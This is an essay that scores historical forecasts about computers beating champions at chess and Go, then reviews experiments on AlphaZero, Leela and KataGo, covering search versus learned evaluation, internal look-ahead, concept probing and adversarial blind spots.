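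The sensible reading of the chess forecast is that a computer would be able to beat the world champion by November 1967. Read literally, the forecast could hardly fail, because no chess federation has let a machine play for the world title. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, twenty-nine and a half years after the deadline.

The forecasters had some reason for optimism. Their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic, and in 1958 they and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that existing programs needed only "moderate extrapolation". But in October 1960 their own chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

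The address also predicted that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Six decades later, Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) found the world still some distance from that future. This part of the forecast gives no date, so nobody can score it.

### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) began by reviewing progress on Simon's four predictions. His main argument was that machines can count out alternatives but cannot zero in on the promising ones. To turn this into a forecast, he sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He put checkers, which has few moves and forced captures, in an area that digital computers could handle, and chess and Go in one that he thought they could manage "to only a small extent". He added that "the boundary is near".

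Dreyfus's second argument was about scoring positions. To score a position, a program might need to recognise when a piece is in danger. That depends on whether something defends the piece, whether capturing it would expose the attacker's king, who is ahead, and so on. Some of these conditions depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a program must either use crude definitions and play crudely, or refine them until they become circular. If so, chess programs would be limited in principle.

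But a program can keep its definitions crude and search deeper. It doesn't need a definition of danger that covers every hidden threat if it can play out the captures and check which side loses a piece. Deep Blue relied heavily on this kind of search. Dreyfus had treated searching and scoring as separate problems, although more of one can make up for weakness in the other.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) says he arranged the game and enjoyed the result. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves next to Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

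Dreyfus was right about that sentence. In his report it begins with "Still", which Papert left out when he quoted it, and it plainly describes the programs of 1965. His game against Mac Hack also proves little about machines, since he had never claimed to be a good player. However, "the boundary is near" was a forecast, and on that point Papert had the stronger argument. Mac Hack played respectable tournament chess. Either that was beyond the boundary, and Dreyfus had been wrong within two years, or the boundary was above the level of most people who enjoy chess, and it was hardly self-delusion to expect more progress.

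Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Dreyfus's theory of computation, Papert wrote, had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". This was a serious omission, because an argument about exponential growth depends on how far a given amount of computing will reach.

Dreyfus still deserves credit for several things. He correctly said that the ten-year forecast was in trouble. In a footnote, he observed that programs without clever rules for discarding moves had done at least as well as programs with them in every field where anyone had compared the two. The same soon became true in chess programming. He also thought that a player who zeroed in and left the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. Distillations'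 *Thinking Machines*, a magazine history of AI, reports that such pairs almost always beat people or machines playing alone.

### Levy's bet and the Lighthill report

In August 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Others joined the bet, and the stakes reached £1,250. In 1978 Levy beat the leading program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½ and won the bet.

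By 1973 Levy had become bolder. He wrote that he would win the bet even if it were extended by ten years, that no program was likely to earn the title of International Master before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He based this on the lack of conceptual progress in more than two decades. He was largely right about the concepts, but programs improved anyway as computers got faster. In 1988 the program Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament, and in 1989 it beat Levy 4–0.

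The British mathematician James Lighthill also published a survey of AI for the Science Research Council in 1973. He found that the field had delivered little of what it had promised, partly because the combinatorial explosion defeated methods that had worked on small demonstration problems. Programs did better where people had built in a good deal of knowledge about one subject. He reported that even the best chess programs had only reached the level of a decent English club player.

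Lighthill was right about general-purpose search. Researchers had hoped that a program such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which used a few all-purpose rules to close the gap between a starting point and a goal, would scale up to hard problems in any field, but it didn't. His criticism applied only to search with weak guidance. It didn't establish a limit on how good the guidance could get, and he didn't anticipate that programs might learn most of it from data instead of having people write it in.

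### Deep Blue, 1997

In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible," he concluded. Hoekenga (2007) quotes the remark in *Mind over Machine*, in her account of the match he lost to Deep Blue eight years later.

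Kasparov and Deep Blue played six games over nine days in Manhattan. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, and he won the first game of the rematch. In the second, he offered a pawn that he expected the machine to take. It kept up its attack instead, and he resigned in a position that people following on the internet later showed he could have drawn. The next three games were draws. He lost the sixth in 19 moves and less than an hour, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

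Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors and examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov examined two, according to a fact sheet for the match quoted by Tech Monitor. The machine also had a library of openings and a scoring function that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had helped to tune. This guidance was much weaker than Kasparov's judgment, but Deep Blue's speed made up the difference.

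Some people gave Deep Blue too much credit. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened, because some of the moves seemed too human for a computer. Distillations recounts that Murray Campbell, an engineer on the project, later revealed that one of those moves, a strange sacrifice in the first game, was a fault. The program had failed to settle on a best move and had picked one at random. Quill & Quire (1997) reported that people in the press were asking whether Deep Blue could really think and whether humanity was obsolete.

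On its website, IBM answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Korf, in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, thought this absurd. Deep Blue's main method was alpha-beta search with a scoring function, and AI researchers had developed much of that method for chess in the 1950s. He suspected that IBM was avoiding the term because it had a bad reputation, partly due to broken promises about chess.

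An article in Distillations goes further, concluding that Deep Blue's win had no bearing on AI's wider future. It treats Deep Blue as brute force applied to one narrow task, and says most researchers think AI with general abilities is "at best, centuries away". The description of Deep Blue is fair, since its chips could only play chess, and ten years after the match Hoekenga noted that no computer could do any of the other things on Kasparov's list. But the narrowness of one machine is not evidence about how long other approaches will take, and the article gives no other support for a figure in centuries.

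The match showed that a machine could play great chess without general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter drew this conclusion at the time, and so did McDermott when he called Deep Blue too narrow to be intelligent. Simon and Kasparov had both assumed the opposite, although Simon expected a great chess machine soon and Kasparov thought there would never be one. Simon had said that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", and Kasparov had argued that a machine able to beat him would have to understand literature.

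### Racing fruit flies

Researchers inside the field also had a complaint, unrelated to whether machines could win. They liked to call chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use as a model organism. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces the phrase to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who used it in 1965 to justify spending expensive computer time on chess.

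Ensmenger explains why chess research settled so firmly on minimax, the method of working backwards from scored positions. It was easy to program, and a 1976 version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. It was also hard to break, so amateurs could tinker with it. Above all, it got stronger with each new generation of hardware, and chess already had tournaments and numerical ratings to show the improvement, which few other branches of AI could demonstrate so clearly.

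Ensmenger argues that building chess programs to win tournaments hurt the field. Newell and Simon had valued chess as a way to study human thought, but these programs taught researchers little about it. He concludes that computers became far stronger players while fewer and fewer people cared.

McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and had bet against Levy, came to agree. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had come to resemble a sport and a business. He added that Deep Thought had needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review for *Science* a month after Kasparov's defeat, he compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. He wrote that there would be some science, "but mainly we would have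 very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy's objection is a good version of the worth claim. He accepted that the machine had won but complained that the field had learned too little from how it won. That doesn't imply any limit on what the next machine could do.

### Go holds out

After 1997, Go was a better example for sceptics than chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10^360 lines of play, compared with 10^123 for chess. Even with alpha-beta pruning and moves examined in the best possible order, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would take about 18 seconds to look 12 turns ahead in chess and 28 days to do the same in Go.

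Judging who is ahead is also harder in Go. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but all Go stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on the stones around it. Go programs were therefore very weak. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best a 29-stone head start and still won.

In July 1997, less than three months after Deep Blue's victory, *The New York Times* published a forecast by Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat people at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of study.

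This remained an accurate description of alpha-beta search for a long time. In 2011 Ensmenger could still report that the top programs played like advanced amateurs and that the number of branches made minimax methods largely irrelevant to Go. But by then the top programs no longer depended on those methods. From 2006 programmers had used Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. The program then plays more of these games from the moves that have done well so far. This method works without a good scoring rule, and it took programs from very weak to respectable play within a few years.

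In 2014, *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had helped invent the method, when a program would beat a top professional without a head start. He guessed ten years, but added that he did not like making predictions.

### AlphaGo, 2016

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, studied those games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. They played in Seoul in March 2016, and AlphaGo won 4–1.

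AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search guided by two kinds of trained network. One proposed promising moves and was trained first on about 30 million positions from human games, then on games against itself. The other estimated each side's chance of winning. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. According to DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Kasparov, even though Go is the harder game.

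AlphaGo's network saved work by steering the search away from unlikely moves, but this sometimes made the search neglect a move that mattered. In the second game in Seoul, the network put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's 37th move at about one in ten thousand. The search selected it anyway, and the move astonished the commentators. In the fourth game, Lee found a move that the network rated about equally unlikely. The program had not searched far enough into it, and AlphaGo then played badly and lost.

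Opinion was divided much as it had been in 1997. Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities, but that the 37th move convinced him it was creative. Within days of the match, the roboticist Jean-Christophe Baillie argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that AlphaGo was not AI, because real intelligence requires a body and interaction with the world. His argument would apply to any program that only plays Go, whether or not it used search to choose its moves.

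### The scores

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Reason offered | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion "within ten years" | Early success with guided search in logic | Deep Blue beat Kasparov, May 1997 | 29½ years after the deadline |
| Dec 1965 | Dreyfus | Digital computers can manage chess and Go "to only a small extent" | Machines can count out but not zero in | Champions lost in 1997 and 2016 | No deadline; wrong after 31 years (chess) and 50 (Go) |
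| Aug 1968 | Levy | No program will beat him in a match within ten years | Programs were far too weak | He won in 1978 and lost in 1989 | Right; McCarthy and Michie were 11 years too early |
| 1973 | Lighthill | General-purpose search will not scale | Combinatorial explosion | Correct for search with weak guidance | No deadline |
| 1973 | Levy | No program of International Master standard before 2000 | No conceptual progress in two decades | Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988 | At least 12 years too late |
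| 1989 | Kasparov | A computer cannot beat the world champion | It would need to understand literature and people | He lost in 1997 | Wrong after 8 years |
| Jul 1997 | Hut | Go may take a hundred years or longer | Beginners soon beat every program | AlphaGo beat Lee, March 2016 | About 81 years too late |
| 2014 | Coulom | Perhaps ten years for Go | Informal guess by a leading programmer | AlphaGo beat Lee, March 2016 | About 8 years too late |
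| Early 2016 | Lee | He will win 5–0 or 4–1 | AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui | He lost 1–4 | Wrong within weeks |

Levy's bet is the only forecast in the table that had a deadline and came true. The enthusiasts did badly. Simon and Newell were wrong by three decades, and McCarthy and Michie lost the bet to Levy. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program for school geometry, expected in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Hut's forecast was off by the most years, but unlike most of the others, he hedged.

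The critics were much better at assessing methods than at predicting what machines would achieve. Dreyfus was right that the programs of 1965 had no equivalent of zeroing in. Lighthill was right about all-purpose search, and those who said that alpha-beta would never master Go have not been proved wrong. But in each case the forecast about machines also assumed that programmers would keep using the same method with the same guidance, and they did not.

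Chess is only a partial exception. The old method won there with faster hardware, so Shannon's low opinion of type A programs and Levy's remarks about concepts were bad guides even to which method would win. But the guidance of search improved in chess too. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Kasparov has since written that a phone app can be stronger than the machine that beat him.

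Training the networks that guided AlphaGo's search took computing power that nobody had in 1997. A defender of Dreyfus could also point to a passage he quoted from Shannon, who suspected that recognising patterns would need a new type of computer, one whose individual components do not carry out "simple, easily described functions". A trained network fits that description rather well. But AlphaGo's networks ran on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out. He kept to that restriction in his book, *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972).

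### How far the record can be trusted

The table is not a fair sample of what people believed, because writers repeat the forecasts that turned out badly wrong. If a chess player had said in 1970 that machines would probably win around the end of the century, the forecast would have been right, but it would have been forgotten. The table also contains fewer independent tests than rows, because the same two matches settled most of the forecasts.

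Later accounts also get details wrong. A recollection on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* dates the ten-year forecast to 1956 and places it in an inaugural address as president of the society. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, dates Dreyfus's critique to 1958, seven years before its publication, which helps it fit a pattern in which philosophers attack AI every thirty years. Even Ensmenger places the Lighthill report in the late 1970s. None of these errors would reverse a verdict, but they matter when the evidence consists of dates.

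The larger problem is that few critics gave dates. Someone who says every year that machines will not beat the champion will be right until the year one does. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's artificial alchemy* calls Dreyfus a "baseline predictor" who always gives the same answer, though the commenter grants that he was mostly right in 1965 and had good reasons. Optimists could also be right eventually by repeating the same forecast. According to Korf, AI researchers promised a chess champion within ten years "almost continuously from about 1960 on", and anyone still promising it in the summer of 1987 was right.

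## Experiments on game programs and their players

Experiments on game programs are better evidence than forecasts about them. Researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how much worse it plays, or train it longer and measure how much less search it needs. They can also look inside a trained network for signs of look-ahead or chess knowledge. Most of this work was done after 2017, when DeepMind replaced AlphaGo with simpler and stronger programs.

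### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Each has one neural network and one search procedure. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move and estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The search is Monte Carlo tree search without the random games. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet scored. The network scores it, and the program adds that score to the running average of every move on the path. To choose a move at each step, AlphaGo Zero takes the one with the highest value of

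Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P is the network's probability for it, and n is the number of simulations that have included it. N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

Under this rule, search results can outweigh the network's probabilities, but only slowly. Suppose c is 1, the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 1%, and A's average score stays at 0.10. After 100 simulations, 80 of them through A, the formula gives A 0.174 and B 0.100 (an untried move has a Q of 0), so the program still doesn't try B. After 225 simulations, 200 of them through A, A has 0.145 and B has 0.150, and the program tries B for the first time. It would need about a million simulations before trying a move with a probability of one in ten thousand.

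The search also trains the network. The program plays games against itself and then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

where z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of simulations that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. (Another term keeps the network's parameters small.) So the network learns to predict who will win and which moves a search would favour. The next search then has better guidance, and gives the network better moves to imitate.

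AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

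These figures show that AlphaZero searched far more selectively than Stockfish, but not that it used less computation. Scoring a position with its large network took much more arithmetic than applying the formula Stockfish used then, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware. Still, Silver and colleagues could fairly describe AlphaZero's search as arguably more "human-like" and compare it to what Shannon had proposed in 1950.

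Alpha-beta search remained competitive, however. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to help score positions, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess program. In Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found handwritten rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to get their guidance from training.

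### Switching the search off

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared chess programs with and without search. The programs included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The researchers also trained their own transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million parameters. Each pair of programs played 400 games, and the programs also tried 10,000 puzzles that each required a full sequence of correct moves.

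| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network's most probable move | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, move leading to the best-scored position | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations a move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, network's most probable move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, move leading to the best-scored position | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations a move | 2858 | 99.6% |
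| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The ratings use the Elo system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. Running 400 simulations made AlphaZero 693 points stronger than playing its network's first choice, so it should score about 98% against itself without search. Critics are therefore right that search contributes a great deal. But Leela's network was so much better than AlphaZero's that, without any look-ahead, it was only 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

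The transformer's training data came from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in those games, and the network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, it estimates the value of every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. Strictly speaking, this is a search one move deep, but the program never examines the opponent's replies.

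In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has a few minutes, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations: people resign lost games, while programs play on; people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

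When the network rated all five of its top moves above a 99% chance of winning, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. In those positions, the researchers had Stockfish confirm the win and choose among the five moves. Search therefore occasionally helped to finish the games behind the 2895 rating, but this help can't explain how the network reached winning positions against strong players.

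A critic could also point out that the network learned everything from Stockfish, which searches. The networks of AlphaZero and Leela learned from searches as well. These experiments therefore show that a program can play very well without searching during the game, but not that it could have learned to do so if no program had ever searched.

### Training in place of search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training replaces in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. He then varied the amount of search they did on the largest board from 1 to 512 positions per move.

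Using ten times as much computing in training could cut the computing needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, with no loss of strength. For example, if a program needed to search 225 positions a move, a hundredfold increase in training would let a network of the same size play equally well by searching only one, which leaves no further search to replace. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computing during a game than in training. One explanation he offers is that a search only has to improve play in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

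The result makes it harder to treat searching programs and knowledgeable programs as different kinds of machine. Two programs could play equally well, one with a lightly trained network and a lot of search, the other with a heavily trained network and almost none. But the rate at which training can replace search comes from one simple game, and all the networks used search during training. Neumann and Gros later found similarly regular gains from computing in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), but that doesn't establish the same rate for chess.

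Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of their games. The same happens if each player draws one random number for each unit of computing and the highest number wins, since the player with twice as many draws holds the highest number two times out of three. Jones suggested that each program might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing, with the better strategy winning. A defender of the objection might like this explanation, but Jones admitted that the match could be a coincidence.

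### The switch to "only memorisation"

Once a program plays well without search, a critic can no longer say that it only searches, but can say that it has only memorised the answers, like Block's table.

The transformer was not literally just recalling positions from its training data. Of the positions in its ordinary test games, 14.7% had also appeared in training, mostly from the first few moves, because chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, though only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. The network also had one parameter for every 57 estimates it learned from, so it could not have stored them all separately.

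Memorization is also a poor explanation for how networks play Hex on larger boards. A 3×3 board has at most 19,683 arrangements of stones, so a network could memorize them all. A 9×9 board has up to 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38. Jones's longest training runs used about two billion samples, so anything the networks gained from more training had to apply to positions they had not seen.

A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. Instead of repeating stored answers, a network might recognise thousands of typical patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, and choose a move that usually works without working out its consequences. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* addresses part of this worry by training a transformer to choose moves and testing it on arrangements of pieces unlike those in its training data. It concludes that the model can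 combine what it has learned in new ways. However, test scores alone cannot show whether a network calculates future moves.

### Look-ahead inside a network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network looks ahead when its external search is switched off. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not, since a simple rule of thumb probably would not be enough for these. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network sees only the starting position, so if it looks ahead, it should somehow represent the rook's move before choosing the knight's.

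Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. The researchers chose a small change to each position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original and measured how far the probability of the right move fell. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. For most other squares the effect was much smaller.

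They then traced how this information travelled. In one part of the network, a single number controls how much information the first move's destination square receives from the later move's destination square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just this number to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.

Finally, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the player's following move from the network's activations, and it was right 92% of the time. A probe can sometimes succeed by doing most of the computation itself, so they also trained one on a copy of the network with random parameters. That probe was right 15% of the time.

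This is good evidence against the view that Leela only matches patterns, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead everywhere, and they tested only whether it follows a single line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it also compares several lines, which would be closer to search. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered to one often made the network choose the other. Cruz could also detect moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, though the seventh only faintly.

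Removing the search program may not remove all the search, because a network trained to imitate a search can apparently learn to do a little of it internally. This affects the mechanism claim, since reading a program's code is no longer enough to determine whether it searches.

Looking ahead does not guarantee a good move either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, recorded the move that Leela's network favoured after each of its successive layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final layer favoured a different one. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, but a learned preference for safe play overrode it.

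To check this explanation, the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Enough external search also corrected the trained network's mistakes. When they ran the kind of search that had produced Leela's training data, it favoured the right move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, argues that language models cannot reason because they have only the intuitive half of AlphaGo, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026). His example is AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which the network rated very unlikely but the search selected. The AI researcher Yann LeCun agreed, saying that real reasoning must involve search.

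The claim that language models cannot reason because they don't search reverses the old objection that chess programs could not think because they only searched. Together, the two objections would rule out every possible machine. The computer scientist David Duvenaud replied that Graepel's more specific complaints, such as that models invent explanations afterwards, also apply to people.

### Chess principles in AlphaZero

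Kakos's complaint about missing chess principles was wrong about the older version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat, because its programmers had written in rules about king safety, pawn structure and much else. AlphaZero is a better test of it because nobody gave AlphaZero any principles.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such principles in the program's network. They took standard concepts from Stockfish's scoring formula and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the network's activations, usually with 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on 30,000 others.

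The researchers could recover many of the concepts this way, at least in part. For comparison, they tried probing the raw board position, an untrained network and randomly assigned labels, and these generally worked poorly. Early in training, the network's assessment of a position depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side has. Later it also depended on king safety and how freely the pieces could move. Over about 128,000 of the million training steps, the relative values it placed on the pieces settled close to the ones in chess manuals.

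Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought the version after 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of material, the one after 32,000 had mastered it, and the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. This matches the probe results.

AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from that of human players, however. Humans began with a strong preference for moving the king's pawn two squares and gradually adopted more openings, whereas AlphaZero tried everything and then narrowed its choices. Separate training runs also settled on different replies to the same opening. The network gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90% in two runs and less than 8% in two others.

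The study undermines Kakos's claim that AlphaZero has no chess principles, and the idea that a program can contain only what its programmers put there. The probes also worked on positions from human games that AlphaZero had never seen, so the result is not just memorisation. But a probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to choose moves. Evidence that a network represents king safety will also not persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness or Searle's causal powers.

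### What grandmasters learned from it

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for ideas that people did not already have. They started with positions where a strong version of AlphaZero chose a different move from a slightly weaker version. In each position, they compared the line the search chose with inferior lines from the same search tree, and looked for a candidate concept, meaning a pattern of activations that was stronger throughout the chosen line.

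Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished one about positions involving the concept, and trained it on examples of those positions. They kept the concept only if this version did better on new examples than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Another filter removed concepts that were easier to reconstruct from human games than from AlphaZero's.

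Four of the world's best grandmasters next tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without explanation, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 puzzles to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which lets it give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move and afterwards called AlphaZero's idea "clever".

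The evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only four players and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions. The players might simply have learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero more directly than improvement at chess. The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, mentions that players often discussed AlphaZero's move in their comments but then picked another.

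Even so, this is the kind of evidence the worth claim requires, and McCarthy found it lacking in computer chess. Top players seem to have taken ideas from a program and applied them to new positions, and the researchers found those ideas partly by examining the program's search.

### A blind spot in Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) exposed a serious weakness in KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses a network and tree search much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat it. The attacker won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounding the ring, rather than by playing good Go. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

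The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and others, including a network with a different architecture. New versions of the attack still worked, although people find these positions easy to handle. One beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move. Another beat the May 2024 version, which had trained further on the attacks, in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations a move.

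The main fault was in the learned evaluation. The network evaluated the ring as safe, so it assigned low probabilities to the moves that would save it and scored the resulting positions wrongly. The search relied on these estimates and concentrated on other moves. The program already searched far more positions than any person could, and searching even more made the attack harder but did not reliably defeat it. The combinatorial explosion still played a part, since a program that could examine every line would not need a good evaluation.

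Neither critic fully predicted this. Hut had expected Go programs to remain weak in general, but they became superhuman with a weakness in certain positions. Dreyfus came closer with his argument about the problem of defining when a piece is in danger. Deeper search let chess programs avoid that problem, but it was not enough in these Go positions. However, he had not foreseen a program that could judge danger better than any professional in ordinary games and then miss it in a ring of stones.

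This failure supports the no-understanding claim more than it supports the ceiling claim. A person who knows how capture works can apply that knowledge to stones in any shape. If KataGo had fully grasped this, the shape of the group shouldn't have mattered so much. Its judgment of danger was evidently less general than its results suggested, though the failure does not show that it understood nothing about Go.

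### How people search

The objection also assumes that people play differently from programs. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) describes how chess players look ahead. They generate candidate moves, imagine the opponent's replies and their own replies to those, judge the resulting positions, and choose a move. This is search, which chess programs do on a larger scale.

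People search far less than game programs do. At a minute a move, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions, roughly 100,000 times as many as a chess master studied by de Groot reported in the 1940s. The master may have examined others unconsciously, but would have needed to examine millions to match AlphaZero.

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed how players manage with so little search. They showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all the advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember "chunks", familiar groups of a few pieces, and associate them with promising moves. A later version of the theory adds larger patterns with slots for details that vary.

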